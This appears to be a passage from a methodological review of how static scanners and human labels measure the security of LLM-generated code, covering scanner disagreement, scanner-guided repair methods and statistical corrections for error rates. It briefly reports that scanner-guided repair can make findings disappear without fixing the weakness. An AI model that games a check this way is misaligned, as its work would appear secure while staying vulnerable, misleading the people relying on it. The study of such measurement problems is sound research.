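Lunghi and colleagues also ran Semgrep's `security-audit` rules and Bandit, at medium severity or higher, on every program. These are the results for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash without any guidance, averaged over three runs:

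| Benchmark | Flagged by Semgrep | Flagged by Bandit | Insecure share of working programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench | 34.1% | 0.8% | 41.0% |
| SecEvalPlus | 2.9% | 2.9% | 62.0% |
| RiskyPy | 90.0% | 90.0% | 45.5% |

The last column covers only programs that do what the task asks, so its denominator is different. This makes little difference to the comparison. Among working programs, at least one scanner flagged 34.3% on BaxBench, 3.5% on SecEvalPlus and 89.6% on RiskyPy.

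Neither scanner's rate of findings corresponds to the share of code that is insecure. SecEvalPlus has the largest share of insecure code but very few findings, while RiskyPy has findings in nearly every program, although the judge rated more than half of the working ones secure.

The paper also gives the share of programs that work and have no findings from Semgrep, from Bandit and from both. Together with its precision and recall figures, this is enough to calculate how often the scanners agreed on DeepSeek's working programs:

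| | BaxBench | SecEvalPlus | RiskyPy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 2 | 12 | 189 |
| Only Semgrep | 55 | 0 | 0 |
| Only Bandit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 109 | 335 | 22 |
| Kappa | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| Insecure programs | 68 | 215 | 96 |
| Insecure programs flagged by either | 22 | 9 | 90 |

Semgrep and Bandit flagged the same working programs on two benchmarks and very different numbers of them on the third. The model and the scanner settings were the same, so the difference comes from the tasks.

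The scanners agreed perfectly but were often wrong. On SecEvalPlus, both missed 206 of the 215 insecure programs. On RiskyPy, both flagged 99 programs that the judge considered secure. Measured by recall plus specificity minus 1, a scanner that flags programs at random scores 0. These scanners scored −0.03 on BaxBench, 0.02 on SecEvalPlus and 0.08 on RiskyPy.

### A finding that the task requires

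BaxBench's prompt requires a web server that listens on the address 0.0.0.0, which makes it reachable from other machines. The tests need this because each application runs in an isolated container. But Semgrep's `avoid_app_run_with_bad_host` rule reports this address as a weakness, so a model can get a finding for following its instructions.

The rule seems to apply only to Flask, one of the three frameworks. Its name refers to `app.run`, which starts a Flask application, while FastAPI programs typically use `uvicorn.run`. A third of the 84 tasks use Flask, and Semgrep flagged 34.1% of DeepSeek's programs. Semgrep's rate on BaxBench may therefore reflect little more than the share of tasks that use Flask.

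Bandit has a rule for this address, B104, yet it flagged only 0.8% of the programs. Lunghi and colleagues don't explain why. The low rate is especially odd because a repair method guided by Bandit did change the address, which reduced the share of DeepSeek's applications that worked from 65.9% to 2.4%. The same method guided by Semgrep left 44.0% working. That is about two thirds of the original share, as one would expect if the repairs broke only the Flask applications.

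Bandit therefore seems to have reported the address during repair, regardless of the framework, but not in the final scan. If the final scan had counted B104, Bandit's flag rate might have been close to 100%. The ranking of the two scanners on this benchmark may depend on that one rule.

The attacks test for other mistakes. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 earlier models in 14 web frameworks. When the prompt gave no security instructions, cross-site scripting succeeded against 99% of the working applications that stored user profiles, and attackers could forge entries in every working logging application. SQL injection, a standard target for scanners, succeeded against at most 3% of working applications in all but one scenario.

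Vero and colleagues chose attacks over scanners because scanners miss vulnerabilities, raise false alarms, often cost money and need support for each framework. A successful attack proves that an application is insecure, but attacks can also miss vulnerabilities, so the 41.0% is a minimum. The attacks aren't completely independent of scanners, since Vero and colleagues used Snyk Code to help find weaknesses in sample solutions when developing the attacks.

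### Weaknesses that neither scanner covers

Semgrep and Bandit have low flag rates on SecEvalPlus because many of its weaknesses have no recognisable pattern in the code for them to match. Across the three models, between 62.0% and 87.3% of the working programs failed a security test, and the scanners flagged only 4.2% to 5.6% of those.

The few findings had a precision between 75% and 83%, which is hardly better than chance because most of the programs were insecure. For Qwen2.5-72B, 80.0% of the flagged programs were insecure, compared with 81.1% of all working programs.

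### Programs that two people label differently

On RiskyPy, the scanners flagged between 80.0% and 93.8% of the insecure programs, which is expected because the tasks were selected for the scanners' findings. The scanners also flagged most of the secure programs. Depending on the model, the judge rated between 39% and 52% of the flagged working programs as secure, partly because it counted only exploitable weaknesses.

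Two software engineers with seven and eight years of experience independently labelled 50 of the programs to check the judge. They agreed on 33 (66%), with a kappa of 0.36. One considered 30 of the programs secure and the other 17, so their insecure-code rates were 40% and 66%. The judge agreed with each engineer slightly more often than the engineers agreed with each other, on 74% and 72% of the programs (kappa 0.46 and 0.47). Where the engineers agreed, the judge gave the same answer 85% of the time (kappa 0.70).

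The judge's labels are therefore about as good as one engineer's, but the share of DeepSeek's code it labeled insecure, 45.5%, depends heavily on how strict a reviewer should be. DeepSeek-V4.1-flash may also have had an advantage on RiskyPy, because it wrote the tasks in the 101-task version and may have written the 73 used here too.

### How the three models rank

The next table compares the models using only their working programs. The separate rates for Semgrep and Bandit are calculated from the published percentages.

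| Benchmark and measure | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Qwen2.5-72B | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench, flagged by Semgrep | 83% | 37% | 34% |
| BaxBench, flagged by Bandit | 25% | 9% | 1% |
| BaxBench, successfully attacked | 67% | 61% | 41% |
| SecEvalPlus, flagged by either | 6% | 5% | 3% |
| SecEvalPlus, failed a security test | 87% | 81% | 62% |
| RiskyPy, flagged by either | 75% | 77% | 90% |
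| RiskyPy, judged insecure | 57% | 58% | 45% |

On BaxBench, the models rank in the same order under both scanners and under attack, with DeepSeek's code the most secure. This is weak evidence that the scanners can rank models, because Qwen2.5-Coder-14B produced only 12 working applications and Semgrep's rates for the other two models are nearly the same. Including applications that don't work also changes the order under attack. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B then looks safest, with successful attacks on 26% of its programs, compared with 32% for DeepSeek and 33% for Qwen2.5-72B.

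The scanners and the security tests also agree on the order for SecEvalPlus, although the scanners' rates differ by less than three percentage points. They disagree on RiskyPy, where the scanners flag DeepSeek's programs most often but the judge considers them insecure least often.

### Twelve improvements, two confirmed

Lunghi and colleagues compared several ways of using scanner findings to make a model's code more secure. In Steering, one of their own methods, Semgrep scans the program each time the model completes a line. If Semgrep reports a finding, the system deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the finding and a recommendation to the prompt, and lets the model continue. Their other method, Comment, goes back to an earlier comment in the code and inserts the scanner's message there.

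They also tested FDSP, an existing method in which the model turns a scanner's report into several possible fixes and repeats this until the scanner finds nothing. FDSP normally uses Bandit, but they also ran it with Semgrep. For a comparison without a scanner, they used Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and rewrites its own code.

For DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on RiskyPy, the results were:

| Method | Works | Works and has no findings | Works and is judged secure |
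|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 96.3% | 10.0% | 52.5% |
| Self-Refine | 89.5% | 26.5% | 63.5% |
| Comment | 81.3% | 22.4% | 45.7% |
| Steering | 82.2% | 57.1% | 64.4% |
| FDSP with Bandit | 77.6% | 53.9% | 66.2% |
| FDSP with Semgrep | 71.7% | 58.4% | 61.6% |
| PromSec | 77.6% | 8.2% | 44.7% |

FDSP with Semgrep ranks first on the scanner measure, with almost six times as many good programs as no guidance, but fourth on the judge's measure. Self-Refine and Steering are nearly equal on the judge's measure, but Steering scores far higher on the scanner measure because only it uses a scanner.

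Comment, Steering and the two versions of FDSP were each tested on three models, which gives 12 comparisons with the unguided code. The share of working programs without findings rose significantly in all 12, by 12.3 to 48.4 percentage points. The share of programs that worked and that the judge considered secure rose significantly in only two, both for DeepSeek. It rose by 13.7 points for FDSP with Bandit and 11.9 points for Steering.

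A result that isn't significant can still reflect a real improvement, especially with only 73 tasks. But in seven of the 12 comparisons, the judge's measure went down.

False alarms explain much of the gap. Of the 189 working programs that DeepSeek wrote without guidance and the scanner flagged, the judge rated 99 as secure. Rewriting one of these 99 to remove its finding improves the scanner measure without making the program more secure, and may break it.

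Repair improved security among the programs that still worked. The judge rated 55% of DeepSeek's working programs secure without guidance and 85% with FDSP guided by Bandit. The overall gain is smaller because FDSP broke many programs.

Lunghi and colleagues also suggest that these methods can hide weaknesses instead of fixing them, but their evidence is limited. In 8.6% to 12.1% of the cases where a Semgrep rule interrupted Steering on RiskyPy, the finding disappeared and the program worked but was still insecure. The remaining weakness may have been different from the one Semgrep flagged.

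Success depended on the kind of fix. Replacing Python's standard XML parser with a safer one is a small change, and Steering solved more cases than it broke for this rule on two of the three models. Removing `eval`, which runs text as code, usually means restructuring the program. Steering solved 21 of DeepSeek's 33 cases and broke none, but it solved two of Qwen2.5-72B's 63 and broke 23.

Guidance did the most damage on BaxBench. Steering's prompt told the models to follow a recommendation only if it didn't conflict with the task, but they removed the required address in 79 of 83 cases where the unguided application had worked. With Steering, the share of DeepSeek's applications that attackers could exploit fell from 32.1% to 22.2%, and the share that worked fell from 65.9% to 48.0%. The drop in successful attacks doesn't necessarily mean the code was more secure, because the test attacks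 can't reach a server that accepts connections only from its own machine.

### A second scanner with the same rules

An obvious remedy is to repair code with one scanner and score it with another. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-4B and Seed-Coder-8B, two small models that repaired their code whenever Bandit reported a finding:

| | Qwen3-4B, before and after | Seed-Coder-8B, before and after |
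|---|---|---|
| No Bandit findings | 9.9% → 52.5% | 5.0% → 59.4% |
| No Semgrep findings | 32.7% → 79.2% | 34.6% → 83.2% |
| Works | 57.4% → 29.7% | 72.3% → 37.6% |

They describe Semgrep as an "independent check" that confirms the gain. But Semgrep had helped select the tasks, and it has rules for many of the same mistakes as Bandit. If a model replaces `eval` because Bandit reported it, Semgrep's finding for `eval` disappears too, even if the `eval` was harmless or the replacement doesn't work.

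Lunghi and colleagues, some of whom also worked on RiskyPy, are more cautious. They treat a fall in Bandit's flag rate after repair with Semgrep as weak evidence of a wider benefit, because both scanners have rules for the patterns that dominate the benchmarks: `eval`, the deserialization module `pickle`, shell commands and XML parsing. With FDSP guided by Semgrep, both scanners' flag rates for DeepSeek on RiskyPy fell from 90.0% to 19.2%.

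Requiring two scanners to agree has a similar limit. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran tested whether their results were robust by counting only the samples that both Bandit and Semgrep flagged. Semgrep flagged no sample that Bandit missed, so this gave the same result as using Semgrep alone.

A second scanner is more useful if it analyses code differently or covers other weaknesses. Sun and colleagues added CodeGuard+, which also uses SonarQube, to make their conclusions less dependent on CodeQL. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues plan to add CodeQL to RiskyPy. But a different scanner can miss the problem, as CodeQL did when it rated nearly all of PromSec's programs secure.

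Tests that run the code avoid the problem of shared rules. *RESCUE* (2025) presents a method that gives a model relevant security knowledge before it writes code. To show that the method's gains weren't a product of static analysis, the paper also evaluates it on CWEval, a benchmark with handwritten functional and security tests. The method still did best on all three models: Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.

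Hidden tests can also show that a scanner understates a gain. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini repaired its CWEval programs over five rounds with CodeQL's findings as feedback. The share that CodeQL classified as secure rose by 5.0 percentage points (about six of 119 programs), while the share that passed hidden functional and security tests rose by 6.7 points (about eight programs). When the feedback came from attacks on the running programs instead, about 30 more programs passed the hidden tests.

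## Combining scanners and estimating the true rate

Writing attacks or tests for every task takes a lot of work, so many studies will probably keep using scanners. Researchers can rely less on a single scanner by combining the verdicts of several or by correcting a reported rate for the scanner's known errors.

### Any, all or a majority

Researchers using several scanners can count a sample as insecure if any of them flags it, if all of them do, or if more than half do. The third rule needs at least three scanners, because with two it is the same as requiring both to flag the sample.

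The first two rules can be tried on the 1,080 GPT-4o programs that Firouzi and Ghafari had people label. The estimated overlap between CodeQL and Semgrep gives these results:

| Rule | Flag rate | Recall | Precision | Recall + specificity − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL alone | 20% | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| Semgrep alone | 40% | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Any | 45% | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Both | 15% | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.24 |

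The reviewers found 39% of the programs vulnerable. The same two scanners report 45% or 15% for the same code, depending on the rule for combining their results.

The last column shows that neither rule is much better than a single scanner at telling secure code from insecure code (random flagging scores 0). With two scanners, the scores for "any" and "both" always add up to the sum of the scanners' own scores (here 0.45), so a higher score for one rule means a lower score for the other.

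Three scanners can give a better estimate of the true rate if their mistakes are unrelated. Suppose 40% of the samples are insecure, and each scanner finds half of the insecure samples and wrongly flags 10% of the secure ones. One scanner alone would flag 26% of the samples.

| Rule | Insecure samples flagged | Secure samples flagged | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 87.5% | 27.1% | 51% |
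| Majority | 50.0% | 2.8% | 22% |
| All | 12.5% | 0.1% | 5% |

The majority rule removes most false alarms here without losing recall. Recall holds steady only because each scanner finds exactly half of the insecure samples. If each found 34%, as CodeQL did on the GPT-4o programs, a majority would find only 27%. If all three scanners always flagged the same samples, every rule would flag 26% of all samples.

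A majority rule can miss nearly all vulnerabilities. In a study by Li and colleagues, at least three of the four scanners that worked best in combination agreed on only two of 165 Java vulnerabilities, or about 1%.

Most studies that combine scanners on generated code use an "any" rule, which counts a program as vulnerable if at least one scanner flags it. Dai and colleagues, for example, required a program to pass all three of their scanners. Bruni and colleagues used an "all" rule, counting a sample as vulnerable only if Semgrep and CodeQL both found the target weakness. I found no study that takes a majority vote across scanners.

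### Two studies that count any finding

*How Well Do Large Language Models Serve as End-to-End Secure Code Agents* (Gong, Gong and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Code Llama 70B and CodeGeeX2 on the 121 tasks of SecurityEval. CodeQL, Bandit and human reviewers each checked the 484 resulting programs for the target weakness, and at least one of the three found it in 76.2% of them.

Human review is useful because CodeQL had queries for the target weakness in only 67 of the 121 tasks. But under this rule, the reviewers can't overrule a scanner's false alarm. Gong and colleagues used these verdicts as the correct answers when they tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could spot vulnerabilities, so a model that correctly dismissed a false alarm would be marked wrong.

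In *Prompt Structure Redistributes, Not Reduces*, Urmi, Pourleyli and colleagues counted a file as weak if Bandit or CodeQL reported anything in it. They gave 424 Python tasks to GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B with five system prompts, from a minimal one to one that warned of malicious users. With the first structured prompt, 290 of GPT-4o's 380 valid files (76.3%) had a finding, and Bandit flagged 289 of them.

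CodeQL therefore added one file. By the same calculation, it added about six to the 911 Llama files that Bandit flagged under the four structured prompts, so the combined rate is in effect Bandit's rate. CodeQL apparently did report weaknesses, but nearly always in files that Bandit had also flagged. Urmi and colleagues included Bandit's low-severity findings, which probably left few files for CodeQL to add.

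The combined rate also hides changes in the severity of findings. For GPT-4o, the rate fell only from 76.3% to 72.0% between the first structured prompt and the one about malicious users. Between the same two prompts, the high-severity share of Bandit's findings fell from 20.8% to 13.6%, while the low-severity share rose from 32.0% to 43.5%. Some of this change came from GPT-4o not doing exactly what the task asked. In a manual check of 15 tasks, it removed or replaced an explicitly requested unsafe construct in three cases with the first structured prompt and in nine or ten with the security prompts.

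The researchers also read some files that neither scanner had flagged and found programs that ran user-supplied SQL, password checks whose timing could leak information, and consoles that let a user run any Python code. They conclude that the combined rate is a lower bound on the security risk. That would follow if the scanners raised no false alarms, but among the GPT-4o programs labelled for Firouzi and Ghafari, half of those that either scanner flagged did not contain the target weakness.

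### Correcting a reported rate

If a scanner's recall and specificity are known, a researcher can work backwards from its reported rate. Solving the earlier formula for the true rate gives:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade answers. The algebra is the same for scanners.

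CodeQL flagged 20% of the GPT-4o programs, with a recall of 0.34 and a specificity of 0.89. The corrected rate is (0.20 + 0.89 − 1) ÷ (0.34 + 0.89 − 1) = 0.09 ÷ 0.23, or 39%. This necessarily matches the reviewers' figure because the recall and specificity come from the same labels.

Dividing by 0.23 multiplies any error in the reported rate by more than four, so even rounding matters. With Semgrep's recall of 0.54 and specificity of 0.68, a reported rate of 40% gives a corrected rate of 36%, and a reported rate of 41% gives 41%.

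Suppose CodeQL flags 20% of 400 new, independent programs. The standard error of that rate is 2 percentage points, so the standard error of the corrected rate is almost 9 points. A 95% confidence interval for the corrected rate would run from about 22% to 56%, even if CodeQL's recall and specificity were known exactly.

In practice, researchers estimate them from labelled samples, which adds more uncertainty. If T is the true rate, p the reported rate from n samples, r the recall from n₁ insecure labelled samples, and s the specificity from n₀ secure ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately:

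[p(1 − p) ÷ n + T²r(1 − r) ÷ n₁ + (1 − T)²s(1 − s) ÷ n₀] ÷ (r + s − 1)²

With 200 labelled programs, 78 of them insecure, the standard error rises to about 15 percentage points. If those 200 were a random sample of the same model's code, the researcher could ignore CodeQL and report the share labelled insecure, which would have a standard error of only 3.4 points. The correction is therefore most useful when the labelled programs come from another source.

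A scanner can still add a little to a random labelled sample through a method called prediction-powered inference. It starts with the insecure share of the labelled programs and adjusts it if the scanner flagged those programs more or less often than the rest:

estimate = labelled rate + λ × (flag rate on the other programs − flag rate on the labelled programs)

The weight λ is small when the scanner predicts the labels poorly. For CodeQL on the GPT-4o programs, it would be about 0.34. If 36% of the labelled programs were insecure, and CodeQL flagged 18% of the labelled programs and 20% of the unlabelled ones, the estimate would be 36% + 0.34 × 2%, or 36.7%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found a version of this method, PPI++, more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction. But a weak scanner still adds little information. With CodeQL's error rates, scanning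 an unlimited number of extra programs would improve precision about as much as adding 17 labels to the first 200.

The Rogan–Gladen correction also fails when a test flags positive and negative cases equally often, because it then divides by zero, as *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains. Llama 3.3 flagged both equally often in the manual check by Dai and colleagues, because it labeled every program insecure.

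An impossible corrected rate, such as one below zero, is another warning sign. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to a model judge that checked whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For a film catalogue with only three labels for non-existent items, three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

If a scanner flags nothing, its results can't be corrected to estimate the true rate, because the formula gives zero or a negative number whatever the recall. *Catching One in Five* (2026) makes this point about a model judge that reported no defects in one set of conversations. The same applies to Cppcheck, which flagged none of the 87 C programs in the COBALT comparison.

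According to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, the confidence interval that Rogan and Gladen originally proposed performs poorly, and several common alternatives don't account for uncertainty in recall and specificity.

### Error rates borrowed from another model

Measuring a scanner's error rates once and reusing them for every new model would save researchers a lot of labelling. This works only if the scanner is equally accurate on each model's code.

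*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly estimates based on model judges can go wrong. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam benchmark. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. One judge, Mistral Large, was much better at grading Qwen's answers (recall + specificity − 1 was 0.38) than Gemma's (0.09).

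| Method, with Mistral Large as judge | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The correction with shared error rates gave an estimate further from the truth than no correction, and its interval excluded the true value by a wide margin. Using separate error rates for each model avoided this mistake but gave an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ gave the right direction for the difference between models but overestimated its size.

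Two studies described earlier allow a similar test for scanners. Of the 500 short programs that Cotroneo and colleagues studied, 54% were vulnerable, while CodeQL flagged 25% and Semgrep about 35%. Correcting those rates with the error rates from Firouzi and Ghafari's GPT-4o programs gives 61% for CodeQL, which is fairly close to 54%, but only about 13% for Semgrep, much further from 54% than its uncorrected rate. The two groups of reviewers also defined a vulnerable program differently, so the models aren't the only reason the error rates don't transfer.

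Borrowed error rates can also make equally insecure systems appear different. In the earlier example where half of each system's programs are insecure, CodeQL reports 17% for GitHub Copilot and 31% for ChatGPT because its recall differs between them. Correcting both figures with CodeQL's overall recall of 0.39 and specificity of 0.92 gives 29% and 74%, widening the gap from 14 points to 45.

### Estimating missed flaws from the overlap

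Capture–recapture, a method that ecologists use to count animals, seems to offer a way to estimate missed flaws without labelling every sample. A researcher catches 100 fish, marks them and puts them back. If 20 of the next 100 fish caught have a mark, the first catch was probably about a fifth of the population, so the lake has about 500 fish. In general:

estimated total = first catch × second catch ÷ number caught both times

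For scanners, each tool's correct findings count as one catch. On the GPT-4o programs, CodeQL correctly flagged about 143 vulnerable samples and Semgrep 227. Both flagged 126 of the same samples. The estimated total is 143 × 227 ÷ 126, or about 258. Together the scanners found 244 different vulnerable samples, so by this estimate they missed only about 14.

The reviewers found 421 vulnerable samples, 177 of which both scanners had missed. The capture–recapture estimate is so low because the method assumes that a sample flagged by one scanner is no more likely to be flagged by the other. In fact, Semgrep flagged 88% of the vulnerable samples that CodeQL had flagged, but only 36% of those that CodeQL had missed, because both scanners tend to catch the same easy cases.

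Someone still has to check which findings in the flagged samples are correct. Using all flagged samples without this check gives 214 × 437 ÷ 166, or about 563 vulnerable samples (52%), which is too high because false alarms inflate both scanners' counts.

Capture–recapture overestimates the number of weaknesses if scanners specialise in different ones. Fu and colleagues confirmed 387 weaknesses but found only 14 duplicates between CodeQL's and Bandit's findings. If each scanner had found about half of these weaknesses, it would estimate a total of nearly 2,900. Most of that total would come from the difference between the scanners' rules.

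Latent-class models estimate the true rate and each scanner's error rates together, without labels. They assume that every sample belongs to one of two hidden classes, secure or insecure, and their estimates are the rates that best explain the pattern of flags. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* covers the same problem in medical research, where it arises when no test is fully reliable.

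Running two scanners on one set of samples doesn't provide enough information to estimate the true rate. Their two-by-two table contains three independent numbers, but there are five unknowns: the true rate, two recalls and two specificities. Three scanners provide seven numbers for seven unknowns, which is just enough for an estimate but leaves no extra data to test the model.

The basic model also assumes that scanners make unrelated mistakes within each class. If T is the true rate, r a scanner's recall and s its specificity, the share of samples flagged by both scanners A and B should then be:

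T × r_A × r_B + (1 − T) × (1 − s_A) × (1 − s_B)

With the measured error rates for CodeQL and Semgrep, this gives about 100 samples flagged by both scanners. They both flagged 166, made up of 126 vulnerable samples (77 expected) and 40 secure ones (23 expected).

The consequences are serious even if a researcher knows both specificities. Solving for the rest would give a true rate of about 10%, with recalls of about 105% for CodeQL and 122% for Semgrep. Recalls above 100% are impossible, so the researcher would at least notice the problem. With three scanners, the model might produce believable numbers that are just as wrong, because its hidden class would probably be "easy for scanners to flag". More complex models allow for related errors, but they need more scanners, some labels or assumptions about the error rates. Adding Bandit to Semgrep would help little because the two have rules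 for many of the same patterns.

### Attacks on programs that passed two scanners

Testing the programs that scanners didn't flag is a more direct way to find what the scanners miss. Pourleyli and colleagues tested the 654 of their 1,355 Python files in which neither Bandit nor Semgrep reported anything.

First, GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, read each of the 654 files in five runs, looking up official CWE definitions each time. The researchers kept a suspected weakness only if it came up in at least three runs, which left 394 in 235 files. The same model then wrote and ran attacks on each one inside an isolated container without network access, again in five runs. A weakness counted as confirmed if the model reported a successful attack in at least three of them.

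By the model's judgment, exploits confirmed 120 weaknesses in 83 of the 654 files that had passed both scanners (12.7%). Another 20 weaknesses were partly confirmed, 208 attacks failed, and 46 were inconclusive.

The results depend heavily on where the files came from:

| Collection | Files scanned | Suspected weaknesses | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedCode | 810 | 315 | 106 (34%) |
| CyberNative | 424 | 42 | 12 (29%) |
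| SecurityEval | 121 | 37 | 2 (5%) |

RedCode supplied 88% of the confirmed weaknesses, but its files are often dangerous on purpose because it tests whether AI agents will run risky code. The paper describes only one collection, CyberNative, as code written by language models, and that collection supplied 12 of the 120. The one-in-eight figure is therefore weak evidence about ordinary generated code.

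A bigger concern is that the same model suggested the weaknesses and judged whether its attacks had worked, and no person checked the results. Repeating each step five times reduces random errors, but not mistakes that the model makes consistently.

All 29 suspected cases of weak random numbers (CWE-330 and CWE-338) were confirmed. Pourleyli and colleagues note that confirming these often means only showing that the generator isn't suitable for cryptography. Using such a generator is a serious flaw in a program that creates passwords, but harmless in one that rolls dice. Another 27 confirmed cases involved uncontrolled resource use, such as excessive memory consumption, which is also relatively easy to demonstrate.

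The study could also have missed many weaknesses. The model never attacked the 419 files in which it suspected nothing, and some attacks may have failed only because the container had no network. If the confirmed attacks are real, the true rate for these files is therefore at least 12.7%. Having a different model judge the attacks, or having people check a random sample of them, would help establish whether they are real.

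Attacks also take much more time and computation than scans. The two scanners needed 77 seconds for all the files, while the model needed about 29 hours and 96 million tokens. In a larger study, researchers could attack a random sample of the unflagged programs and use the result to estimate how many weaknesses the scanners missed.

### How far to trust human labels

Recall, specificity and every correction based on them depend on people judging which programs are insecure, and how well those people agree varies greatly. Firouzi and Ghafari's two reviewers reached a kappa of 0.94, while the two engineers who labelled RiskyPy programs for Lunghi and colleagues reached 0.36.

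Much of the difference probably comes from the questions the two pairs were asked. The first pair had to decide whether a program contained one named weakness, and the second whether it contained any vulnerability that an attacker could exploit in the context of the task. The second judgment requires assumptions about who uses the program and where it runs.

The engineers mainly differed in how strict they were. In 15 of their 17 disagreements, the same engineer considered the program secure and the other didn't. One judged 40% of the programs insecure and the other 66%, so their kappa couldn't have been higher than 0.51 even if they had ranked the programs in the same order.

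Reviewers can still agree when the question is broad. Cotroneo and colleagues' reviewers looked for any weakness and disagreed on only about 2% of the programs, but the programs were short, and the reviewers didn't have to decide whether an attacker could exploit a weakness.

A correction can only bring a scanner's rate closer to the rate under the labeller's definition of insecure code, so even a perfect correction would give different rates for the RiskyPy programs depending on which engineer's labels it used.

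Labeling code only for particular weaknesses makes the labels consistent but can make a scanner look worse than it is. Firouzi and Ghafari say they don't know whether the scanners' findings for other weaknesses were valid. If half of Semgrep's 210 apparent false alarms were real weaknesses of other kinds, and no other programs had such weaknesses, the true rate would rise from 39% to 49%, and Semgrep's recall + specificity − 1 would rise from 0.22 to 0.44.

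### What a study should publish

Readers need the version of each scanner and the exact rules it ran. Gong and colleagues name the versions they used, CodeQL 2.16.6 and Bandit 1.7.8. For Semgrep, a version number isn't enough, because its automatic rule selection downloads rules separately and these can change. Lunghi and colleagues avoided this problem by saving a fixed copy of the 225 rules they used. A study should also state the lowest severity it counted and how it treated programs that a scanner couldn't analyse.

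Researchers should publish each scanner's verdict on each sample, along with the rule, CWE number and severity of every finding, so that others can apply a different threshold or combine the scanners in another way. *Prompting Techniques for Secure Code Generation*, for example, reports Bandit's and CodeQL's results separately and provides the full CodeQL output.

The paper itself should include the overlap table, which has only four numbers for two scanners and eight for three. Readers can use these numbers to calculate percent agreement, Jaccard overlap, kappa and the rates under each combination rule.

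People should also label a random subsample, including programs that no scanner flagged. Checking only the findings gives a scanner's precision but can't show how much it missed. With CodeQL's results on the GPT-4o programs, labelling 40 flagged and 160 unflagged programs would estimate the true rate with a standard error of 3.3 percentage points. Splitting the 200 labels evenly would raise the error to 3.9 points, because most programs, and most of the uncertainty, are in the unflagged group. The study should publish the question the labellers answered and their agreement before discussing differences.

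Researchers who correct a rate should also publish the uncorrected rate, the recall and specificity they used, and confidence intervals for both rates. For comparisons between models, Fiedler recommends measuring recall + specificity − 1 for each model and reporting the difference. When that value is low or differs greatly between models, he advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing the correction that gives the most favourable result.
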